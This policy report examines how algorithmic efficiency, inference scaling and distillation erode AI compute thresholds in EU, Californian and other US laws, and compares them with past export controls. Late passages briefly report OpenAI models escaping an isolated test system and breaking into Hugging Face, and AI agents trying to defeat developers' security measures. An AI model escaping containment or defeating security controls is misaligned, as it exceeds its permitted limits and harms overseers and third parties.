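In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to o1. It fitted a curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models at different amounts of pre-training compute, then used the curve to estimate how much compute the non-reasoning GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across three maths and science tests and two families of models, the gains ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

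That tenfold gain isn't due to training alone, because reasoning models also write much longer answers. Epoch AI partly separated the two effects using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users turn extended reasoning on or off. Epoch found that training and longer answers contributed about equally, which for a tenfold gain would mean a factor of about three from each. The comparison assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed.

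About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. Maths gained a lot, while creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken gained little. Programs can check maths answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier, but this doesn't explain every result.

Further gains may be harder to get. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published results to compare reinforcement learning with inference compute as ways to improve a reasoning model. Matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Developers could make such large increases at first because they had started with very little reinforcement learning, but Ord expects further increases of this size to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*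 (2026) replies that this ratio is based on little data.

How much reasoning training helps also depends on the model it starts from. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this with chess, where the researchers could control all the training data and check every move. They pre-trained small models on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning, and then applied reinforcement learning on puzzles. Models with more pre-training did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning and improved faster as it continued. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern in maths. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence that more pre-training helps than of how much it helps.

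On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly made the chess models more likely to play correct moves they already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes led them to play correct moves they had almost never played before. It reliably raised the share of puzzles solved at the first attempt, but for the larger models it did little to raise the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would succeed. Someone who can check answers and try repeatedly may therefore get part of the benefit of reinforcement learning from a model that never had it.

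### More computation per answer

The best controlled evidence on inference scaling comes from *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The study tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt (a token is a word or part of one). The models could submit up to 999 answers. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, increasing the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the average score by 11.7 percentage points. On expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised it by 11.9 points. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, about 600 times the usual budget added only 0.3 points.

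Results varied a lot around the averages. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, and the margin of error on the gain was 11 points either way. A model also got credit if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a user often has to choose one without knowing which is right. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, results fell on most benchmarks.

Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, that length was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on simulated attacks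 by up to 59 per cent, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill. A model can therefore pass a test for dangerous abilities with a small budget but fail it with a larger one.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for converting inference into training compute, with both measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = pre-training + 0.7 × inference

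By this rule, a model from the 3,000-chip contract, trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would perform like a 10^26 FLOP model if its users spent about 5.6 times as much compute on each answer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, found a roughly similar exchange rate on GPQA Diamond. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens to reach a score that the others reached with 111,300, or about 14 times as many. (The post calls this 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but its own token counts give about 1.2.)

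In Ord's more dramatic example, a 10^24 FLOP model performs like a 10^27 FLOP one when given 10,000 times as much inference. Ruiloba Portilla doubts this, because scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every period the post examines. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given token budget. However, the number of tokens at which scores level off has generally risen over time, so a limit measured today may not hold for next year's models. A fivefold increase in inference is a much safer assumption than a 10,000-fold one.

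Whether a bigger model gains more from extra tokens depends on the test. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as much per extra token, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more. Larger models tended to have the advantage on harder tests, perhaps because the smaller model could already do fairly well on the easier ones.

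### Learning from a stronger model

Orca, in the table above, is a useful case because Davidson and colleagues could estimate the training compute of both Orca and ChatGPT, which it roughly matched. Orca's developers started with a model that had taken about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train, then used about 2 × 10^21 more to fine-tune it on millions of detailed answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatGPT had probably taken about ten times as much compute as Orca. That estimate is loose, since OpenAI hadn't published ChatGPT's training compute and the two models differed in design and data. GPT-4, which generated some of the answers, had taken perhaps 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 240 times Orca's total.

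More recent cases need much less data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading models. The report doesn't convert the improvement into training compute, so it's hard to compare with Orca's tenfold gain. For small models, distillation can also work better than reinforcement learning. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek got better results by training small models on a larger model's reasoning than by having them develop their own through reinforcement learning.

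Distillation mostly helps followers. A partial exception is a model that uses a lot of compute on each answer, because it can act as its own teacher. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, which plays the board game Go. The system searched thousands of possible continuations before each move, then trained to predict the result of that search without searching. The improved model could then search even better, and the cycle repeated.

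Unlike Go, most tasks have no definite winner, but in coding a program can check the answers. Davidson and colleagues cite models that wrote their own coding puzzles and trained on the solutions that worked. The gain was over 22 for about 0.04 per cent of the original compute, though the comparison was with models that had no fine-tuning for coding. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions now favour this kind of self-training because developers are building smaller models that are cheaper to run, but the data can't show whether companies have made it work across many tasks.

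### One model, before and after

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models show how far physical compute and capability can separate. V3 is the base model, and R1 is the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from it. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical study, gives V3's size as 37 billion active parameters (those the model uses for each token) and its training text as 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training took

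6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The main training run for DeepSeek's V3 used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that the run cost about $5.3 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Turning V3 into R1 cost $294,000, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. If chip time is priced the same way in both figures, this second stage added about 5.5 per cent to the compute, or 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The two stages together would then have used about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below the threshold.

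If reasoning training helped V3 as much as Epoch AI estimated it helped o1, the tenfold gain would make R1 equivalent to a plain model trained with 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the threshold. A gain of just over threefold would reach the threshold. On a task that doesn't benefit from reasoning, the equivalent would stay at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the same model could be above the threshold for maths but below it for creative writing.

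The tenfold figure may be too high for this pair of models. DeepSeek had already distilled an early version of R1 into V3, so V3 had some of the benefit before the second stage began. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of that fine-tuning at about $10,000. Epoch AI made no estimate for the pair, partly because of this distillation.

The second stage was small enough for a modest compute contract. At their rated speed, the 3,000 A100s in the earlier example could complete V3's pre-training in about 41 days and R1's additional training in just over two days. A customer with only 100 of these chips would need more than three years for the pre-training, so it couldn't realistically build such a model from scratch. But it could improve a model that somebody else had published, because the additional training would take less than ten weeks.

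A single user's inference takes even less compute. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so a user who runs 50 million tokens through R1 uses about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, around a millionth of the pre-training total. But the total across all users can be very large. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference uses about four times as much compute as training, and argues that any measure of a model's performance should include inference.

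Ord sees a problem with including inference compute in a legal threshold, because thresholds are supposed to identify dangerous models and a model's inference compute depends on who is using it and for what. Ord's alternative is a second, lower threshold for models whose post-training lets them benefit from heavy inference, though this would make the rule more complicated. According to Ruiloba Portilla, MIRI has proposed a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. By the estimate above, R1's second stage would have exceeded that limit.

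*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the general ways a capable model can stay below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or rely on heavy inference. Developers have ordinary commercial reasons to do all of these, so a low compute count is not in itself evidence that anyone is avoiding the rules.

### Hosted and released models

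The options for responding to later improvements depend on who holds the weights. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or alter the model on their own hardware.

The developer of a hosted model can test it again when a new tool or agent method appears. It can also watch how customers use the model, limit how much they run it, block a risky feature or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can still repeat the tests, but it can't recall the copies if the results are bad. Ansari adds that users can fine-tune away the safeguards inside a model. Controls on the hosting platform can still work after this fine-tuning, but they only affect people who use the platform.

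The decision to release weights therefore has to allow for enhancements that nobody has invented yet. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means applying protections before measured capability reaches the level considered dangerous. They think a developer that monitors a hosted model and can respond quickly may need a smaller buffer. The right size for a released model is hard to determine because the gains from reasoning training alone ranged from 1 to 100.

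Ord suggests that open weights may become less dangerous if models need a lot of inference to perform well, because anyone who downloads the weights, or steals those of a hosted model, has to pay for that inference. But the cost of a given level of performance is falling quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on one broad index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although the rate varies enormously between scores. Part of the fall comes from newer and smaller models, so the cost of running an old model falls more slowly. Distillation also lowers the cost. In the healthcare study, a distilled version of R1 with 8 billion parameters ran on local hardware, a size that was chosen with the budgets of small clinics in mind.

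Hosting doesn't give the developer complete control either. Customers can train another model on a hosted model's answers, as Orca's developers did with GPT-4, and that model keeps working after the hosted one goes offline.

A hosted model needs chips every day, so its compute supplier can still stop it from running years after training ended. Once a developer has released the weights, ending its compute contract stops only the developer's own use of the model.

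## What lines do AI laws draw today, and how can those lines move?

The European Union and California have both put training compute thresholds into law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the EU's threshold without a new law, but only the legislature can change California's. Both laws place duties on a model's developer and none on a company that supplies chips, so lowering a threshold affects a compute contract only through its effect on the customer.

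### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Every developer of such a model must document how it works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires the developer to test it for dangers, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

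A model belongs in this upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to judge directly, so under Article 51 regulators presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can contest this when it notifies the Commission, but it has to show that its model is an exception because specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. If the Commission isn't persuaded, the upper tier's duties apply.

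The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after a warning from an independent scientific panel. It considers factors such as the model's size, its benchmark results and how many people use it. DeepSeek's R1, at roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, is well below the threshold but could enter the upper tier this way. The EU can therefore designate small, efficient models, but only one at a time and after someone has noticed what the model can do.

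A developer with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after a refusal. One such reason could be that the model has fallen behind, since the test compares it with the most advanced models.

The duty to notify often begins before training ends. A developer has two weeks to notify after it crosses the threshold or learns that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate compute in advance, so they usually know early. A large reservation of chips could therefore be evidence of when a developer knew.

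### What the Commission counts

The Act's preamble counts pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data toward a model's total compute. Synthetic data is training material produced by a model, so the total includes the operations a large model uses to write examples for a smaller one. The preamble doesn't mention the operations used to train the large model. If GPT-4's answers helped to train a smaller model, as they did with Orca, the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4 would apparently not count toward the smaller model's total.

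In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to calculate training compute. It expects developers to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts, and it accepts two methods. A developer can work from the model's design, using the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Or it can multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, the running time and the share of the rated speed they achieve. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent.

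At 40 per cent of their rated speed, the 3,000 A100s in the earlier example would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, and would pass the EU's threshold after about ten months. If that estimate is off by up to 30 per cent either way, the true figure could be from 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^25, so a developer this close to the threshold can't tell from the estimate alone whether it has passed it.

The guidelines also treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model as the provider of the result, with a provider's legal duties, if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This substitute figure would fall if the Commission lowered the threshold.

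The one-third rule leaves out most of the post-training enhancements that developers use. Turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about 5.5 per cent of V3's training compute. If another company had done the same work on the published V3 weights, it would have stayed far below the one-third threshold, even if the work had improved the model as much as ten times more pre-training would have. To reach a third of V3's training compute, a firm with 100 A100s would need to run them at full speed for more than a year.

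The Commission calls the one-third rule an indicative criterion, and its guidelines don't bind the courts. But a rule based on the model's performance would be much harder for a small company to apply, since the company might have to finish the fine-tuning to find out whether it had become a provider.

### If the Commission lowers the number

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments to consider. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it. Another reason to raise it is that the upper tier is defined by reference to the most advanced models rather than a fixed level of danger.

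The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by adopting a delegated act, a regulation that an existing law authorises it to write. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend this to six. With efficiency tripling each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 1.7 in six months. The process is therefore slow relative to the technology, though faster than passing a new law. The Digital Omnibus, a law the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify the Act, concentrated on delaying the rules for high-risk AI systems and left the threshold unchanged.

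If a delegated act lowered the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would be just low enough to cover DeepSeek's R1. The upper tier's duties apply to whoever provides a model with systemic risk, regardless of when it was trained. On a plain reading, DeepSeek would have two weeks to notify the Commission and would then have to meet those duties for a model it had already released. It would also lose an exemption from some of the technical documentation, which is available to developers who publish their weights under a free licence only if the model doesn't pose systemic risk. DeepSeek could test R1 again and report incidents, but it couldn't recall the copies that people had downloaded.

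When the EU's rules first took effect, Article 111 gave developers of general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines add that these developers don't have to retrain a model where they can no longer undo what they did in the past. Because the cutoff date is fixed, a model released in 2026 gets no extra time, even if the compute threshold falls the week after its release. The Commission could delay the start of a new threshold, but Article 51 doesn't require it to.

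A developer with a training run already under way would have to compare the run's planned total compute with the new threshold. If the planned total exceeded it, the two-week notification period would start, and the developer would have to prepare for the other duties before release.

The compute contract wouldn't change, so the customer would owe the same amount. The supplier wouldn't have to report anything. The commercial risk comes later, because Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The developer might then still have to pay for the chips it had reserved to run the model.

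### California's number

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines three terms, listed on the California Department of Technology's website. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Counting integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the law by using whole-number arithmetic, which some chips can use for AI. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute on it. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

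The largest developers have the most duties. They must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and issue a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Under the revenue test, a frontier developer can acquire these extra duties on January 1 because its sales grew, even if its models and chips have not changed.

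California counts the compute used for the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A customer's total therefore starts from zero with each new model but accumulates if the customer keeps training the same one. The table applies this rule to the 3,000-chip contract, used at its full 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, and to two cases of modification.

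| What the developer does | EU (10^25) | California (10^26) |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a new model from scratch every year with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk, every year | Never a frontier model |
| Trains one model further every year with 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic risk from the first year | A frontier model during the fourth year |
| Turns its own 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP model into a reasoning model, as DeepSeek did | Below the presumption | Not a frontier model |
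| Adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP to another company's 10^26 FLOP model | Becomes the provider of the modified model | Probably not a frontier developer |

In the second row, the contract comes to serve a regulated model even though the legal threshold and the customer's annual compute use stay the same. Cumulative counting can therefore change the legal position in a way that progress in algorithms cannot. In the last row, the two laws give different results because the EU compares the modification with the original model, while California counts the compute the developer itself has used. California's wording leaves some room for argument, but a company that had used only 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have a good case that it wasn't a frontier developer.

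If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, the law would cover developers of older models, because its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that "has trained" a model above the threshold. A company that finished a 3 × 10^25 FLOP run last year would become a frontier developer when the change took effect, unless the legislature wrote in an exemption. It probably wouldn't have to issue a transparency report on the old model, because that duty arises before a deployment. It would need one for its next model, or for a substantial modification of the old one. A company with a run in progress would also become a frontier developer immediately if it "intends to use" more compute than the new threshold, because the definition includes a company that has "initiated the training." The contracts behind both models would continue as before.

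### Who can change California's number?

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to review the three definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department may only send recommendations to the legislature, according to the text reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. It accepted public comments until 1 June 2026. A California state register listed no finished report as of August.

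The department has to consider whether developers can tell, ideally before training, if the law will apply to them. It also has to aim for definitions that are simple and that outsiders can verify. A count of physical operations does fairly well on all of these, while effective compute, which outsiders can't easily check, does badly. The criteria therefore make it much easier for the department to recommend a different number of FLOP than a different kind of threshold. (A threshold that adjusts by formula could still be simple if officials published the result each year.)

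The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. California could therefore adopt a federal threshold through the yearly review, even if Congress didn't override state law.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have allowed faster changes. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, it would have let the state's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, so that the law could keep up with technology. Legislators had removed this power by September 2025. A later Assembly analysis lists the removal among several changes made to satisfy opponents, along with raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a plan for independent audits.

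Without that power, the law changes slowly. Moses (2026) explains in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that new California laws usually take effect the following January, unless they pass with a two-thirds vote as urgent measures. If the department recommended a threshold in January 2027 and the legislature adopted it that year, it would normally apply from January 2028. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold chosen to match a particular capability would be three times as high as intended by the time it took effect. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57 times a year, it would be 57% higher than intended.

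SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, would have set an initial threshold of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, and let the state's Government Operations Agency change the operations figure from 2027. According to the text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the agency would also have set the figure for fine-tuned models, subject to a minimum cost of $10 million. If the agency hadn't acted by January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force until it did.

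The bill's dollar amounts would have limited how many more models the agency could cover by lowering its compute threshold. At the price of DeepSeek V3's training run, 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, and $100 million buys roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP. So even with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the law would not have covered models trained at that price with less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The bill adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation but not for the falling price of compute, so the amount of compute needed to reach them would have risen as chips got cheaper.

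SB 1047 would also have treated suppliers differently than the laws now in force do. Companies running large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, ask about their intentions, and be able to shut down their use of the cluster. If the agency had lowered the threshold, these duties could have applied to a customer the supplier had signed years earlier.

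Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* quotes Newsom's warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give "a false sense of security". The power to lower the compute threshold would have answered part of this objection, within the limits set by the dollar amounts.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act has resembled California's law more closely since the legislature amended it in March 2026. It now combines a threshold of 10^26 operations with a $500 million revenue test for large developers. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 used training cost instead of revenue, and it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That clause was unusual because it regulated a small model according to the model it was distilled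 from, but the $5 million minimum would have excluded many cheaper distillations.

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that states have mostly adopted modest measures that match existing industry practice, while more demanding bills have failed.

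Lowering New York's compute threshold would have much the same effect as lowering California's where the two laws' definitions match. Developers of older models could come under the law, a developer partway through a training run would have to check its planned total, and the compute supplier could keep performing its contract. The same would be true in Illinois to the extent that its law regulates developers based on how much compute they have used. No one would have to renegotiate a compute contract, though a developer facing different deadlines in several states might want terms that let it pause a run.

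### Is 10^26 still the frontier?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the company's 2026 models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If that figure counts compute the way California does, most of those models aren't frontier models under the state's SB 53. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained, or started to train, even one model with more than 10^26 FLOP, but SB 53 wouldn't require it to publish transparency reports on the models below that threshold. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, any of those models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic risk.

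Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the 10^26 that President Biden's executive order introduced in October 2023. The compute needed for the capabilities that the order's threshold covered in 2023 would have fallen tenfold in three years if g were about 2.15, which is close to the 2.1 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated. At a g of 3, it would have fallen 27-fold, and a threshold covering the same capabilities would need to be about 3.7 × 10^24. At a g of 1.57, the threshold would need to be about 2.6 × 10^25. Anthropic's figure is therefore reasonable if the aim is to keep covering those capabilities, but the evidence on efficiency would support a number several times higher or lower.

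The investor David Sacks, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, thinks a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is far too low. In October, a draft bill written by Anthropic was circulating in Congress. Sacks replied that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on 30 November. Leading models use about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed figure, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks argues that small developers would find it harder than large ones to afford compliance, so the rule would help companies like Anthropic compete against them.

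McCandlish and Sacks appear to disagree about where the frontier is, but both could be right about the compute, because a few very large models may use 10^27 FLOP while many other capable models use less than a tenth of that. OpenAI, for instance, trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5. The disagreement is partly about whether "frontier" should mean the largest training runs or the most capable models. SB 53 directs California's reviewers to keep the definition of a frontier model at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which doesn't settle which meaning applies.

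The most persuasive part of Sacks's case is the word "eventually", because more companies will be able to train above a fixed compute threshold as chips get cheaper. At DeepSeek's prices, a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. A revenue test would protect many of these companies. California's $500 million test, for example, would spare most start-ups the heaviest duties, though frontier developers below that line still have some. How much Anthropic's proposal would burden small companies depends heavily on how it defines a large developer. Small companies that sell their models in Europe already face a threshold of 10^25 FLOP there.

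A revenue test also has a drawback, because it exempts a small firm that reaches a dangerous capability by distilling a leading developer's model. The fastest efficiency gains have appeared in distillation. Setting the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP wouldn't solve the problem of such a firm, because it may train with much less compute than that.

A federal law could also weaken rules that states have already passed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes Anthropic's draft as stronger than a rival federal bill in some ways and weaker in others, but doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. A developer could therefore face a lower compute threshold but have fewer duties.

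Anthropic's chief executive argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that legislation moves too slowly (Amodei, 2026). But the draft bill's threshold of 10^25 is also a fixed number, and it will need changing within a few years if efficiency gains continue at the rates above.

### California looks beyond the threshold

In September 2026 Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI, and AI agents that had tried to defeat their developers' security measures. The Government Operations Agency, which would have set SB 1047's threshold, published its recommendations on 18 November.

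The main proposals listed in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) do not include a new compute figure. They would have the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, and would cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

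If baseline standards applied to every AI company, it would matter less whether the threshold for other duties was 10^25 or 10^26. Testing during training would affect runs in progress much more than SB 53 does, since a developer might have to let outsiders examine a model before it was finished. A cap on self-improvement could restrict how a customer uses its chips even if the customer never trains a large model, because AI research can consist of thousands of small experiments.

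Lowering the compute threshold would bring more models under California's law, but it wouldn't change which incidents developers must report. In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated system during a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. KQED reports that the law didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, because it covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

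*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and twelve co-authors, lists which companies to cover among several choices California still has to make in carrying out SB 53. The report warns that acting too early can lock in ineffective rules, while waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. California may make some of these choices soon. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

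The emergency shutdown power could affect existing compute contracts more directly than the agency's other proposals. If the state ordered a developer to stop running a model, the developer might have no use for chips it had reserved under a multi-year contract. Its losses would then depend on whether the contract let it cancel, use the chips for something else or stop paying while the order lasted.

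## What happened when export controls reclassified computers and chips already on the market?

Unlike AI laws, which impose duties on developers, export controls apply to hardware, and the United States has often changed which hardware they cover. Through the 1990s it repeatedly raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence, which released more machines from control. Since 2022 it has mostly tightened the limits on AI chips. In both periods, people who had lawfully received a machine could generally keep using it, but the changes affected them when they wanted to resell, upgrade or repair it, or buy another.

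### A new classification applies to the next transaction

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the list of controlled goods, software and technology and issues export licences. Each entry on the list has a code and a technical description, so a chip's speed can determine which entry it falls under. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the code, the destination, the buyer and the intended use.

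A licence may be needed to export an item from the United States, re-export it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the supercomputer restrictions of 2022 apply when someone exports, re-exports or transfers an item knowing that it will go into a supercomputer in China. Owning or running a chip is not one of these transactions. If BIS moves a chip to a stricter entry, the change applies to later sales, and sales already completed stay lawful.

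The term "transfer" covers a change of end use as well as a change of user. A data-centre owner who puts chips to a different use may therefore need a licence, even if the chips stay in the same racks.

A completed sale doesn't protect the buyer of an illegally exported chip. A rule called General Prohibition Ten forbids people to use, store or service an item if they know that its supply broke the export regulations.

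### From 195 to 190,000

In the 1990s, regulators rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which measures speed rather than the total computation used in AI laws. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that in 1992 any export above 195 MTOPS needed a licence. By 2004, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

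*Computers* (1994), a rule from BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, raised the threshold for a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500. In 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by security risk. Exports to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Israel, and until 2000 it had a lower limit for military buyers than for civilian ones. The rules essentially banned exports to tier 4, which included Iran and Iraq.

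Congress added a second limit in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and if one of several departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise this level only after sending Congress a report and waiting. The wait was originally 180 days, as a U.S. Senate hearing record confirms. An October 2000 amendment, reproduced in the U.S. Code, cut it to 60 days.

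| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Notice level (MTOPS) | Notice level in force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | none | n/a |
| November 1997 | 7,000 (unchanged) | 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
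| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

These figures come from McLoughlin and Fergusson; the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000); the 2001 rule reproduced by vLex (2001); the final increase published by the Bureau of Export Administration (2002); and audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress.

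The wait left the notice level below the licence limit. The notice level of 12,500 took effect on 14 August 2000, and sixteen days later the President announced a licence limit of 28,000, effective immediately. For the next six months, an exporter could sell a 20,000 MTOPS computer to a civilian buyer in China without a licence but still had to give notice and wait ten days.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise in the threshold over eight years. That is about 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.8-fold yearly gain in training efficiency that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated for language models. At 2.4-fold a year, the appropriate threshold would change by a factor of about 1.5 during a 180-day wait and 1.15 during a 60-day one. Either wait was tolerable while the threshold was rising, because delay mostly meant extra paperwork.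 If a threshold is falling because the technology is becoming more dangerous, sales that the new threshold would cover can go ahead during the wait.

### What the auditors found

The 1997 law required each report to Congress to cover whether other countries could supply comparable computers, every military use of computers at the new level, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO repeatedly found the reports inadequate.

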